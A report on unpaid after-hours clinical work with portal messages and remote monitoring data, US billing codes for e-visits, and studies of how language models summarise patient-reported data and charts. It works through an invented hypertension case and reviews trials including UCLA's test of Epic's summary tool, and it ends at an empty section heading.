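### The duty to review data that arrives at night

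Suppose a man with heart failure steps on a connected scale at 10 p.m. on a Friday and finds he has gained two kilograms in three days, which can mean that he is retaining fluid. The reading enters the EHR within seconds, but the first person to see it may be a nurse on Monday morning. If he had called the clinic instead, he would have reached its out-of-hours line.

Clinicians fear that they become responsible for a reading as soon as it enters the record, whether or not they have seen it. The French general practitioners raised the question of medical liability, and the Ontario physicians listed increased liability among their complaints about messages. These reports are evidence of clinicians' worries and don't establish that a doctor is legally required to read everything a patient's device uploads. The worry alone is enough to create work, because a cautious physician may log on at the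 weekend to check.

Patients may expect more than the clinic has promised. Brückner and colleagues' review includes a study of an app that lets patients send information about their surgical wounds after leaving hospital. Patients and surgical staff disagreed about how much feedback patients should get. The AAMC advises health systems to tell patients how long a reply normally takes and to give them a phone number for urgent problems.

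A clinic can also assign one person to review incoming data first. Therapists who treat people after strokes and brain injuries wanted a care coordinator to do this and alert colleagues when necessary, and the epilepsy professionals suggested a nurse. This moves much of the work into paid hours if the clinic employs enough coordinators. Hughes and colleagues think most clinics are far from working this way, partly because clinicians lack standard procedures for acting on the data.

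### Why the time is often unpaid

American insurers pay many practices a fee for each service, which for most of the system's history meant a visit or procedure. A physician who sees 15 patients and answers 15 messages may bring in the same amount as one who sees 15 patients and answers none. Many employers base part of a physician's pay on relative value units, the points that Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, assigns to each billable service. Physicians earn no points for unbillable messages. The AAMC found that health systems increasingly pay clinicians for portal work, but one respondent still described it as an "additional task without additional compensation or time to complete".

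A salaried physician earns the same whether she finishes at 5 p.m. or 9 p.m. American law exempts practising physicians from overtime pay, but a clinic must pay an hourly nurse whom it asks to stay late for the same messages. Whether the physician's evening work is unpaid therefore depends on what her salary was meant to cover. A salary based on a 50-hour week may already cover some of the messages, but one based on 40 hours and a full list of appointments does not.

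In British general practice, working time is counted in sessions, which the British Medical Association's model contract for salaried general practitioners sets at nominally 4 hours 10 minutes, including paperwork as well as appointments. If online requests and test results take another hour, the doctor has still worked one session. Partners, who own the practice, share the income left after expenses. Much of that income is a yearly sum for each registered patient, so the practice receives nothing extra for a patient who writes 20 times a year.

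### What American insurers pay for

Since 2020, Medicare and private insurers have paid for some message exchanges, known as e-visits. The two main conditions are that the exchange involves medical decision-making and takes at least five minutes of the clinician's time over seven days (Holmgren, Grouse and colleagues, 2024, *Changes in Secure Messaging After Implementation of Billing E-Visits by Demographic Group*). The patient also has to start the exchange. A message about a problem the clinician dealt with at a visit in the previous seven days counts as part of that visit.

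Remote monitoring has separate billing codes for supplying a device and for the time staff spend on the results. CoachCare's *CMS’s 2026 Final Rule* lists the older thresholds, and ChronicCareIQ's *Care Management Updates from Medicare in the 2026 CMS Physician Fee Schedule* lists the lower ones that Medicare added in 2026. Both companies sell monitoring services.

| Code | Pays for | Threshold in 2026 |
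|---|---|---|
| 99421 | Online evaluation | 5–10 minutes over 7 days |
| 99422 | Online evaluation | 11–20 minutes over 7 days |
| 99423 | Online evaluation | 21 minutes or more over 7 days |
| 99445 | Monitoring device | Readings on 2–15 days out of 30 |
| 99454 | Monitoring device | Readings on 16 or more days out of 30 |
| 99470 | Time spent on monitoring | First 10 minutes in a month, including a live conversation with the patient or caregiver |
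| 99457 | Time spent on monitoring | First 20 minutes in a month, including a live conversation with the patient or caregiver |

Since 2026, a clinic has been able to claim the device payment for a patient who sends readings on only 12 days of the month. Reviewing the readings still doesn't by itself qualify the clinic for the separate payment for time. If a physician spends eight minutes on a Sunday evening reviewing a month of blood pressures and decides that all is well, and nobody else works on that patient's monitoring that month, the clinic can bill for the device but not for the physician's time.

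The monitoring rules may change again in January 2027. UTHealth Houston's *2027 CMS MPFS Proposed Rule* describes a proposal from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, to replace the existing monitoring codes with four new ones. CMS announced the final rule for 2027 on 4 November 2026. According to Vaidya (2026), in *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years*, the rule means Medicare will stop paying for monitoring that clinics contract out to other companies in January 2029, instead of January 2027 as planned. Clinics that rely on these companies to check readings would then have to use their own staff or monitor fewer patients.

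### Two messages, one fee

On Tuesday evening a patient asks through the portal whether to skip breakfast before Thursday's blood test. Her physician opens the message, checks the order, sees that it includes a fasting test, and writes a two-sentence reply. This takes three minutes and involves no medical decision, so the practice can't bill for it. If the physician answers ten such messages in an evening, she does half an hour of unpaid work.

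The next message is from a man who has measured his blood pressure at home for two weeks. The readings are too high, and his ankles have been swollen since he started his current tablets. The physician spends 12 minutes reading the list, checking his kidney function and other medication, choosing a different drug, sending the prescription and explaining the change. Three days later he asks whether mild dizziness is normal, and she spends four minutes answering. The total of 16 minutes within seven days meets the threshold for code 99422.

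Small changes would remove the fee. If the man had come in about his blood pressure five days before he wrote, the messages would have counted as part of that visit. If he comes in about it within the seven days, the 16 minutes count towards the new visit. The physician also has to track her time and decide the claim is worth making. Because the fee requires a minimum amount of time, a clinician who cuts a six-minute answer to four minutes loses it.

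### What happened when health systems charged

UCSF Health, the University of California, San Francisco's health system, began letting clinicians bill for patient messages on 14 November 2021. Patients saw a warning about a possible charge before they sent a message. Fierce Healthcare's *More health systems are billing for electronic patient-provider messages, study shows* reports that the weekly average fell about 3% in the first months, from 59,648 messages to 57,925. Holmgren and colleagues tracked message volume until August 2022 and found a 2.0% drop, small enough to be due to chance.

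Becker's Hospital Review reported that clinicians billed for about 2% of message threads. JUCM puts the earlier weekly figures at 50.6 billed e-visits and 19,739 threads. At that volume, 2% would mean nearly 400 bills a week, which is a large increase but still leaves 98% of threads unpaid.

Mayo Clinic started charging in August 2023 and saw a larger fall. Patients sent 8.8% fewer messages in the first six months than in the same months a year earlier (1,653,708, down from 1,813,818), according to Healio's *Billing patient portal messages means fewer messages, somewhat satisfied providers* (2025). HealthDay's *Modest Decline Seen in Portal Messaging With Billing Implementation* reports that clinicians billed for 5,183 messages, or 0.3%. The number of messages therefore fell by about 31 for each one billed. If the charge caused the fall, it was mainly because patients had been warned that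 they might have to pay.

Neither comparison can prove that charging had this effect, because both compare one period with an earlier one and have no comparison group of clinics that did not charge. The UCSF comparison also began during the pandemic, when people had unusual reasons to write to their doctors.

More than two thirds of the Mayo clinicians who answered a survey said that billing for messages had not reduced the time they spent on them. This may be because the saving is small. A physician who used to receive 15 messages a day would receive one or two fewer, which at 2.3 minutes each saves about three minutes a day. Half of the respondents were still satisfied with the billing, and 69.2% said it took little or no effort.

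The revenue was probably small. If each bill had brought in $40, Mayo would have collected about $207,000 in six months, or roughly 13 cents for every message its patients sent. Other health systems seem to collect little too. Ten of the 40 in the AAMC survey billed for medical advice messages, and only 0.5% to 3% of those messages met the criteria for billing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found modest declines in message volume and few physicians who billed. It describes proposals to base fees on the complexity of the question, as predicted by software, so that payment would depend less on time spent.

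### Who should pay

The argument for payment is that changing a prescription by message involves the same kind of decision and the same responsibility as changing it at a visit. If only the visit earns money, the practice has a reason to ask the patient to come in. Maria Byron, senior author of the UCSF study, argues in UCSF's *Patient Email Volume Stays Steady After E-visit Fees Are Put in Place* (2024) that billing helps support the time clinicians need and gives patients more convenient care. UC Davis Health's *Billing changes for patient E-Visits and telephone calls* (2024) lists physicians' workload among its reasons for charging. A respondent to the AAMC survey called messages "added work after work that was unpaid until we billed".

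The main objection is that even a small fee, or the chance of one, may stop patients from writing about something important. In the 2005 trial, 48% of patients surveyed were willing to pay for electronic correspondence with their doctor, and the median amount those patients would pay was $2 a message. *Use of Patient Portal Messaging and Self-Reported Copays Among US Adults* (Liu, Kirch and colleagues, 2025) cites much higher charges, estimated at $14 to $40 when insurance does not cover a message. In its survey, 13.1% of people aged 50 and over who used portal messaging said they had paid or been charged for it. The share was 16.6% among the privately insured and 15.9% among people with Medicaid, the public insurance for those on low incomes, even though Medicaid usually protects patients from such costs. The Medicaid estimate is imprecise.

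UCSF's figures partly support the objection. Messages fell by 10.3% among patients aged 18 to 49, by just over 5% among Latino and Asian patients, and by 14.4% in a small group of mostly people who pay for their own care. The last figure is the least reliable, because that group's weekly numbers swung widely before charging began. Messages from Medicaid patients hardly changed, and those from patients over 65 rose. Nobody knows how many of the unsent messages would have been about something that needed treatment.

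Fees also fall most often on the people who need the most care. *Use of and Medical Decision-Making in Portal Messages* divided 7,653 people with type 2 diabetes into three groups by how often they wrote. Clinicians had billed for at least one exchange with 19.9% of the most frequent writers and 3.8% of the least frequent. The frequent writers were more likely to have an insulin prescription (72.4% compared with 50.5%), so they probably had more to ask about.

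Among patients who saw the warning, Mayo found no difference in emergency service use between those who sent their message and those who did not. This is reassuring about immediate danger but provides little evidence about slower harm, since a patient who decides not to report high blood pressure is unlikely to need an emergency department in the next few months.

A health system can pay its clinicians for messages without charging patients. *Recommendations to Address Barriers to Patient Portal Use Among Persons With Diabetes*, a study of clinics that serve many people on low incomes, suggests waiving the patient's share of the fee while still billing the insurer. The AAMC recommends paying clinicians for inbox time whether or not anyone can bill for the message. The 2026 study of Epic data recommends that health systems build that time into clinicians' schedules. Scheduled inbox time would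 do the most to keep messages out of the evening, but an hour a day replaces two or three visits, so the employer loses the income from them and other patients wait longer for an appointment.

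## How a language model summarises patient-reported data

Software that summarises patient-reported data uses both ordinary code and a language model. Its designers decide what data to collect, what to pass to the model, what instructions to give it, how to calculate the figures and how to show the result. A poor choice in any of these can hide a fact the clinician needs.

### Two weeks of data from one patient

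Take an invented patient, a 66-year-old woman who takes ramipril for high blood pressure. Her clinic asks her to measure her blood pressure every morning and evening for two weeks, keep a symptom diary, and come in on Wednesday 18 March. She types her readings and diary entries into the clinic's app.

| Date | Morning | Evening | Diary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 2 March | 138/84 | 134/82 | "Coughing at night again" |
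| Tue 3 March | 136/82 | 132/80 | – |
| Wed 4 March | 134/82 | 136/84 | "Cough, slept badly" |
| Thu 5 March | 137/83 | – | – |
| Fri 6 March | 133/81 | 135/83 | "Cough" |
| Sat 7 March | – | – | – |
| Sun 8 March | 136/82 | 134/80 | – |
| Mon 9 March | 135/83 | 132/80 | "Cough bad, up three times" |
| Tue 10 March | 138/84 | 142/86 | – |
| Wed 11 March | 146/88 | – | – |
| Thu 12 March | 149/89 | 151/91 | "Slept better" |
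| Fri 13 March | 152/90 | 514/92 | – |
| Sat 14 March | 153/91 | 155/93 | "Headache" |
| Sun 15 March | 156/92 | 154/90 | – |

At 9:40 p.m. on the last Sunday, she also sends a message of about 300 words. She first asks whether to bring her monitor on Wednesday. Then she describes the cough, which has been keeping her husband awake too, and writes, "so I stopped the ramipril last Tuesday". After a paragraph about her daughter's house move, she mentions "a tight feeling in my chest" while carrying shopping upstairs on Friday, and says it went away when she sat down. She ends by complaining about the car park.

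A dry cough is a common side effect of ramipril, so her doctor would probably want to discuss a different drug. The chest tightness is more urgent because it can be a sign of heart disease, and somebody should assess it before Wednesday.

### Collecting the data

A clinic can ask fixed questions or let software ask follow-up questions. Fixed questions are quick and their answers are easy to compare, but patients may leave out whatever the questions don't cover. Pichi's *Feasibility, safety and clinician-assessed quality of a large language model-based system* describes an eye clinic where patients scanned a QR code before the visit and filled in a questionnaire, typically in 85 seconds. An automation program then put the answers into a standard form and added the time.

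A chatbot can follow up on an unclear answer. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that chooses each question based on the possible diagnoses and the information still missing. AMIE summarises what the patient has said and invites corrections before offering any assessment.

A chatbot can still focus on the wrong problem. Ten good questions about this patient's cough might never bring up her chest. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) recommends that the chatbot ask what else is troubling the patient before it asks about one symptom in detail.

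Designers also have to decide how to handle gaps and mistakes. Shetgaonkar and colleagues suggest that generative AI could fill in missing values. In a clinical summary, leaving the gap visible is safer, because an estimated 135/82 for Saturday 7 March would look like a measurement. Mistakes are easiest to correct at the moment of entry. If the app had flagged 514/92 on Friday evening, the patient could have checked her monitor again.

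### Choosing what the model receives

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This patient's fortnight of data would fit easily, but years of notes combined with readings from several devices might not. Designers can limit the period covered, replace individual readings with daily averages, or use a search program to pick out relevant passages. Each method can exclude something important. A search for passages about blood pressure, for example, might miss the sentence about the shopping.

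In the prototype by Pakianathan and colleagues, the clinician chooses the period the summary covers. If this patient's doctor chose the last seven days, the summary would give an average systolic pressure (the first number) of 147, but it would not show that the average had been 135 the week before.

*Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems of this kind that a more capable model would not have solved. Both occurred in an app where people with cancer record symptoms, medication, vital signs, mood and free-text journal entries. Hospital staff gave some of their lowest ratings to summaries that seemed out of date because the screen didn't show which period they covered. Staff also reported errors in medication doses, but the software had never given the model the information they were looking for.

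Adding material from the EHR causes the opposite problem. This patient's medication list still includes ramipril, so a model that receives the list but not her message will probably describe her as taking it. If the model receives both, it needs an instruction to report the conflict. Sorin and Klang recommend that clinicians be able to tell what the patient has just reported from what was already in the record.

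### Calculating averages and trends

The patient entered 24 of the 28 readings the clinic asked for. A simple program can reject one of them, 514/92, as impossible and average the other 23, which gives 141/85. Including the mistaken reading would raise the average systolic pressure to 157. A language model given the same table might leave the reading out, silently change 514 to 154, or include it as entered, and the doctor could not tell which from the average alone.

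The main reason to calculate with ordinary code is that a language model predicts a number just as it predicts a word. Newer models usually get simple calculations such as averages right, but nothing forces them to follow the same procedure each time, and a wrong average can look as plausible as a correct one. Code applies the same rule to every patient. A programmer can test it in advance on data with known answers, and it can report how many readings it used and which it rejected. Many current models can also write and run a short program. The program then does the arithmetic, but the clinic still has to make sure that it treats missing and impossible readings the same way every time.

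Sorting readings into categories is also better done by code. Pakianathan and colleagues gave their model a list of ranges in which stage 1 hypertension was 130–139/80–89 and stage 2 was 140/90 or higher. This patient's average of 141/85 is stage 2 by its first number and stage 1 by its second. The list had no rule for that case, but one line of code can supply it.

But code can't determine which comparison matters. The two-week average hides the rise, while comparing calendar weeks shows systolic pressure going from 135 to 147. The most useful comparison is between the days before and after she stopped ramipril, when her average went from 135/82 (13 readings) to 150/89 (10 readings). That comparison needs the date she stopped, which a language model can find in her message and simple code probably can't. "Last Tuesday" most likely means 10 March, when the readings begin to climb, but it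 could mean 3 March, so the software should show the doctor the date it used alongside the patient's words.

### Writing the prompt

The prompt is the instruction that the software sends to the model along with the data. Pakianathan and colleagues told their model to act as a health data analyst and make no assumptions or recommendations. For most of the summaries, they also set a limit of three or four sentences and 200 characters, or about 30 words. Mentioning the chest tightness and the stopped tablets would use up most of that. A tight limit saves reading time, but the model has to leave something out, and designers can't be sure in advance what it will be.

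Pichi set the model's temperature, which controls how much its wording varies between runs, to zero. The prompt prohibited diagnoses, treatment recommendations and unsupported inferences, and required fixed headings such as medications, medical history and "red flags", or signs of possible danger. Fixed headings help a clinician find things quickly, but they also give the model a place to write "none" when the patient didn't answer. Sorin and Klang advise recording a symptom as denied only if the patient denied it. The "red flags" heading poses another problem because deciding that something is dangerous is itself a clinical inference.

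The same model can perform very differently depending on its prompt. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots that all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some had detailed instructions for preparing a patient for a visit step by step, while the control had only a minimal prompt. Clinicians who didn't know the study's design rated 67.2% of completed conversations as comprehensive throughout when the chatbot had detailed instructions, compared with 50.6% when it had the minimal prompt.

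A clinic can test a prompt before any patient uses it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* (2026), physicians listed the facts a good history should contain for each of 66 cases. Simulated patients then talked to chatbots with detailed or minimal prompts, and physicians counted how many of those facts the chatbots elicited. This count reveals questions the chatbot failed to ask, which nobody can detect by comparing a summary with its transcript.

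### Generating the text

A model can change the meaning when it paraphrases. It might turn the patient's 12 March entry, "slept better", into "cough resolved after stopping ramipril", which is plausible but isn't what she wrote. It might also report eight days without a diary entry as eight days without symptoms. Sorin and Klang give the example of a patient who says "I think this is anxiety", which the summary records as "Symptoms caused by anxiety". They recommend keeping the patient's own words where a medical term would change the meaning.

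The patient can check the summary before it goes to the clinic. She is the most likely to notice if a symptom such as chest tightness is missing, and she can say what she meant by "last Tuesday". She may still approve a summary that contains errors if she is tired or doesn't understand the medical terms. The software has to include her corrections in the version the doctor reads.

### Linking statements to their sources

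A link lets the clinician open the reading, diary entry or sentence behind a statement. One participant in Pakianathan and colleagues' study wanted to click on an average and go straight to the chart. Careology, which makes the cancer app, added the source data to its summaries after hospital staff tested them. Researchers have also built checkable summaries of clinicians' own notes. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a test comparing such summaries with the EHR alone.

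The link behind an average should open the list of readings, with any excluded ones marked. However, a link may lead to a real sentence that doesn't support the statement, and a clinician who sees the link may assume that somebody has checked it. Links also don't reveal omissions, since every link in the summary can work even if the model leaves out the chest tightness. Software could reduce this risk by highlighting the parts of a message that the summary didn't use, although the doctor would then have more to read.

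### Displaying the result

A good summary of this patient's fortnight might look like this.

| What the doctor reads | What a click opens |
|---|---|
| **Needs prompt review.** "A tight feeling in my chest" while carrying shopping upstairs on Friday 13 March. It went when she sat down. Other episodes: not stated. | The sentence in her message |
| **Medication.** Reports stopping ramipril "last Tuesday" (probably 10 March) because of a cough at night. The clinic's list still shows it as current. | The sentence in her message and the medication list |
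| **Home blood pressure, 2–15 March.** Average 135/82 up to 9 March (13 readings) and 150/89 from 10 March (10 readings). Four readings missing. One impossible entry excluded (514/92, 13 March). | All 24 entries |
| **Diary.** Entries on 6 of 14 days: cough on 2, 4, 6 and 9 March, "slept better" on 12 March, headache on 14 March. | The six entries |
| **Her question.** Should she bring her monitor on Wednesday? | The first lines of her message |

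The summary puts the most urgent item first, although she mentioned it near the end of her message. It gives the rise in blood pressure and the date she stopped the tablets, and leaves the doctor to judge whether one caused the other. It omits the house move and the car park.

Where the summary appears also affects how clinicians use it. Pichi's system had no connection to the EHR, so staff had to transfer each approved summary by hand. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, showed theirs to doctors on the patient's phone to stop them pasting it into their notes. If a summary sits beside the charts, clinicians may read it first and look at the charts only for confirmation. One of Pakianathan and colleagues' participants described doing this, saying "my eyes would be more focused on confirming it". This is faster, but clinicians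 are more likely to miss whatever the summary left out.

Timing matters most for the first item. If the software prepares its summary for Wednesday's appointment, the report of chest tightness goes unread for more than two days. Sorin and Klang recommend that such a system alert staff as soon as a patient reports something potentially urgent, without waiting for the interview or the summary to be finished. Somebody has to be on duty on a Sunday night to receive the alert, so the tool may add to after-hours work.

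### What the tests measured

Only one of the six studies in the table timed clinicians with and without the tool.

| Study | Material summarised | Design | Clinician time | After-hours work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakianathan and colleagues | Invented activity, sleep and blood pressure data | 16 professionals, with and without summaries | Not measured | Not measured |
| Tao and colleagues | Chatbot interview | Randomised trial, 2,069 patients | Consultation and reading time | Not measured |
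| Brodeur and colleagues | Chatbot interview | 100 patients, no comparison group | Not a stated aim | Not a stated aim |
| Tan and colleagues | Chatbot conversation | Randomised study, 802 adults | Not measured | Not measured |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Cancer symptoms, vital signs and journals | Ratings by 19 hospital participants | Not measured | Not measured |
| Pichi | Eye clinic questionnaire | 50 visits, no comparison group | Not measured | Not measured |

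In most of these studies, the model wrote summaries for an upcoming visit or for clinicians to rate. None tested summaries with clinicians working through an inbox of messages and readings in the evening, where a direct effect on after-hours work would be easiest to see.

### The cardiac-risk study

Pakianathan and colleagues came closest to testing summaries of device data. Their 16 participants, aged 23 to 42, specialised in cardiac rehabilitation and physical activity counselling, and 12 regularly worked with data that patients had collected. Each participant reviewed a year of data for each of six invented people at moderate, high or very high risk of heart disease. They saw charts alone for three of these people and charts with AI summaries for the other three, in random order. After five to seven minutes with each person's data, the participant adjusted a draft exercise plan.

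Average task load on the NASA scale was 24.5 out of 100 with summaries and 27.4 without. Average usability was 90.6 out of 100 with summaries and 85.9 without. Both differences favoured the summaries, but neither was statistically significant, and a study this small could easily miss a modest benefit. Scores were good even without summaries, which left little room for improvement. Participants were about equally confident in their exercise plans, at 4.38 out of 5 with summaries and 4.27 without.

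They were more positive in interviews. Fifteen of the 16 said the summaries helped with information overload or with making sense of the data, and six said they saved time and effort. A participant described no longer having to "make a summary in my head". These are impressions, since nobody timed the reviews and the sessions had no strict time limit. One participant who was used to such charts said the summaries made little difference to her own understanding but would be very useful to a general practitioner. If she is right, the summaries may help the clinicians who most need them more than the study suggests, but it didn't test any of those clinicians.

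The prototype used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to calculate averages. After the sessions, the researchers generated 35 summaries with the same settings and compared 184 averages in them with the true values. The mean deviation was 3.96%, but the median was 0.47%, so most averages were almost exact and a few were far off. The mean deviation was less than 1% for blood pressure and more than 10% for minutes of moderate or vigorous activity.

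An error of 1% in the invented patient's blood pressure would be harmless. An error of 10% would turn her 135 into 149 or 121, and either could lead to the wrong treatment. A 10% error in activity could make someone who exercises for 155 minutes a week appear to fall below the World Health Organization's minimum of 150. GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old and a current model would probably do better, but ordinary code would have made none of these errors even at the time.

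One participant noticed that a summary had put a person in a stage of hypertension when their readings didn't meet its cut-offs. The study didn't measure how many errors the other participants missed. Participants who trusted a summary more were also more confident in the plan they made with it. That is good when the summary is right, but several worried about what would happen when it was wrong, and one said "we need to trust them in the right way". Another feared that sports scientists would become lazier. Participants also wanted to know how the system produced its statements, where the patients' data went, and who could access it.

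The researchers generated the data with programs written by ChatGPT, and they acknowledge that it lacked the gaps and noise of real readings. A model that summarises a complete year of invented data well may do worse with a diary that has entries on six days out of 14.

### Chatbots that take a history before the visit

Tao and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a summary of what patients report can save clinicians time. They randomly assigned patients at two busy hospitals in western China to use a chatbot called PreA on their own before seeing a specialist, to use it with help from staff, or to see the specialist as usual. The 111 specialists covered 24 disciplines. Patients could speak or type, and spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot. The specialist read its report before the consultation.

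Consultations lasted an average of 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes when they hadn't. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading a PreA report and four seconds on the control report, which contained only the patient's age and sex. The net saving was therefore about 65 seconds per patient, which would come to half an hour over 28 patients. Help from staff made no significant difference.

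It isn't clear how much of this came from the summary of the history, because PreA's reports also suggested diagnoses, tests and treatments. Of the 72 specialists who found the tool useful, 63 named the suggested diagnoses among its most valuable features, and 56 named the history. It's also unclear whether a one-page form would have worked as well, because the comparison was with a nearly blank report. Sorin and Klang recommend comparing AI intake with a brief form, and counting the time that patients and other staff spend as well as the doctor's.

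The time saved seems to have gone into seeing more patients. Doctors in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar doctors outside it. This comparison wasn't randomised, so the doctors who took part may have been faster anyway. Still, more patients can mean more notes, results and messages after the shift, so an American primary care physician who used the saved time this way might finish later in the evening than before.

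The Chinese hospitals also differ from American clinics in how often doctors write down a patient's history. Tao and colleagues compared a sample of PreA's reports with the specialists' notes and found that about three in ten of the notes had no history. A doctor who often writes no history has less note-writing to take home. The trial didn't measure work after the shift, so it can't show whether these doctors had any for PreA to reduce.

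Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE at a primary care practice in Boston in 2025. A hundred patients with urgent but non-emergency problems typed answers to its questions up to five days before their appointment. The clinician received the full transcript, a summary and a list of possible diagnoses, and afterwards answered questions about preparedness, trust and possible harm. Clinicians found the material useful for preparing. Sorin and Klang describe later interviews in which clinicians said they could check information already collected and spend more of the visit on patients' concerns and on management. If that is typical, clinicians use any time saved within the appointment, which may well improve care but won't let them finish their evening work earlier.

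The study had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether visits or notes became shorter. It also took a lot of physicians' time, because a physician watched every conversation live and spoke with the patient afterwards. No physician had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. The patients were a selected group, each with a single main complaint and able to use a laptop, desktop or other device larger than a phone.

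Other chatbots mainly help the patient. In Tan and colleagues' study, 73.8% of those who used the chatbots with detailed instructions felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% in the control group. The chatbots also wrote a summary, but independent clinicians rated it, not the patients' own doctors. Users completed the full preparation in only 58% of conversations, so a clinic relying on these summaries would need another way to collect information from patients who didn't finish.

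Sorin and Klang also describe two small pilots. In a spine clinic, a chatbot in the waiting area produced more complete histories, as measured by an 18-item checklist. In a children's emergency department, 31 patients or caregivers gave histories to ChatGPT while they waited. Reviewers liked the summaries but noticed that some left out details of earlier visits. The summaries were not used in the children's care. Sorin and Klang report no figures on clinician time or after-hours work for either pilot.

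### Cancer, eye and mental health clinics

Most AI research on patient-reported outcomes in cancer is not about writing summaries. *Artificial Intelligence for Patient-Reported Outcomes in Oncology*, a review, reports that models combining survey answers with falling step counts can predict unplanned hospital admissions within seven days. A risk score is quicker to read than a written summary, but it doesn't show the clinician what the patient said.

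Ahmad and colleagues, who work for Careology, tested summaries written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. Nineteen participants from Guy's and St Thomas' in London, including cancer nurses, doctors and physiotherapists, compared the summaries with the patients' data. Most of their ratings for accuracy, completeness and relevance were 4 or 5 out of 5. Independent reviewers might be harsher, because the participants had volunteered to help with testing and Careology was preparing to launch the product.

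The company also had a second language model check 103 summaries against the data. It gave 23 of them less than full marks for faithfulness. The problems included a wrong body weight, a completed chemotherapy appointment described as upcoming, and symptoms described as improving without enough evidence. Some were only failures to follow an instruction to name the patient in every sentence. At least one may have been the checker's mistake, since it flagged "Nov 21st" because the data gave the date as 21 November 2025. A person therefore still needs to review the checker's results.

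Cancer patients' journals are a promising place to look for time savings, because patients write them between visits and someone eventually has to read them. Ahmad and colleagues' reviewers read the summary and then all of the data, as a careful test requires, so the summary added to their reading time. A trial of clinical use would have to let clinicians decide how much to read, then record the time they spent and the problems they missed.

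Pichi tested summaries of patient questionnaires in a clinic for uveitis, an inflammation inside the eye. Two clinicians judged that 44 of 50 summaries needed only minor edits or none. They found no invented diagnoses or medications, and nothing that contradicted what patients had written. But with only 50 summaries, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 6%. Even so, twelve summaries received less than full marks for faithfulness to the patient's answers.

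Patients typically took 85 seconds to complete the questionnaire, while Pichi gives 8 to 10 minutes for taking a history in person. This difference doesn't show that clinicians saved time, because they still took a history at every visit and Pichi didn't compare their time before and after. Copying the summaries into the record may even have added work. In 12 of the 62 eligible visits, patients didn't complete the questionnaire because they preferred to talk, had language difficulties or ran into technical problems.

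There is even less evidence from mental health care. Pakianathan and colleagues cite MindfulDiary, which uses a language model to help psychiatric patients keep a journal, as an example of summarising such material for clinicians, but not as evidence that it saves time. Among the larger chatbot studies, Tao and colleagues excluded people with psychological disorders, Tan and colleagues excluded those with known mental health disorders, and Brodeur and colleagues excluded appointments about mental health. Psychiatrists therefore can't learn from these studies whether an AI summary of a patient's mood and sleep records would be safe or save them time.

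## What trials of AI chart summaries found

Researchers have tested chart summaries more thoroughly than summaries of patient-reported data. Several health systems have tried chart summaries in working clinics and hospital units, and a few compared clinicians' logged time with and without the summaries. Most of these health systems used either Epic's summary tool or one they had built.

### The UCLA trial

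In early 2026, Chin, Zhu and colleagues gave Epic's tool to a randomly chosen half of 284 outpatient clinicians at UCLA Health. The trial lasted 90 days and covered 42 specialties. According to UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, the trial's registration page, the researchers balanced the groups on whether clinicians already had an AI scribe, how demanding they found their work in the EHR, and how long they spent reviewing charts.

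The tool selected recent notes automatically, or clinicians could choose the notes themselves. According to Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes trial registrations, the tool was limited to 30 notes or 24,000 characters (roughly 4,000 words). The EHR did not save the summaries. UCLA did not intend clinicians to put them in their notes, and clinicians could ignore them.

The main outcome was the physician task load score, reworded to cover only chart review before a visit. It fell by 27.4 points out of 400, according to Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026). On the 0–4 Stanford scale, burnout fell by 0.20 and work exhaustion by 0.24. But clinicians spent only 1.2 seconds less per visit on the chart.

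Clinicians used 14.2% of the 74,474 summaries the tool generated. The tool produced about eight summaries per clinician per working day, of which clinicians used a little more than one on average. The share they used fell from 21.5% in the first month to 10.5% in the third. Over the same period, the proportion of clinicians who used the tool at all fell from 88.7% to 66.2%.

Low use explains part of the small time saving. If 1.2 seconds is the average over all visits, and the whole saving came from visits where the clinician used the summary, those visits became only about eight seconds shorter. Reading a summary also takes time, and 57.1% of users had concerns about inaccurate information or the tool's limitations, so many of them probably checked it against the notes.

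The share of users who were unlikely to recommend the tool was 22 percentage points higher than the share who were enthusiastic about it, but two thirds of clinicians were still using it in the third month. Yesil Science's conclusion that clinicians rejected the tool therefore goes too far.

The fall in task load is harder to interpret because clinicians rated their own workload and knew whether they had the tool. Those who had it may have expected to feel better, and those who didn't may have been disappointed. Clinicians with the tool could also attend weekly meetings about it for the first three weeks, and this attention could have improved their ratings.

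*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review, reports that in UCLA's earlier trial of two AI scribes, task load fell by 39.9 and 31.7 points and work exhaustion by 0.27. A scribe drafts the note for a whole visit, while clinicians in the summary trial used only about one summary in seven. It would be surprising if such light use relieved exhaustion almost as much. Perhaps clinicians saved the summaries for their most complicated patients, or found it reassuring to have one available. Clinicians' expectation that the tools would help could also account for much of the fall in both trials, and neither design can separate this effect from a real benefit. A trial could separate them better by giving the control group something that looks equally new, such as a tidied list of recent notes.

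Yesil Science reports no after-hours result. UCLA planned to collect time measures from Signal, which can report pajama time, so the researchers may have the data. A saving of 1.2 seconds per visit adds up to 18 seconds over 15 visits, too little on its own to affect after-hours work. Clinicians could still have done less after-hours work if they moved chart review from the night before to just before the visit, but the average time per visit can't show that.

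### Other tests of Epic's tool

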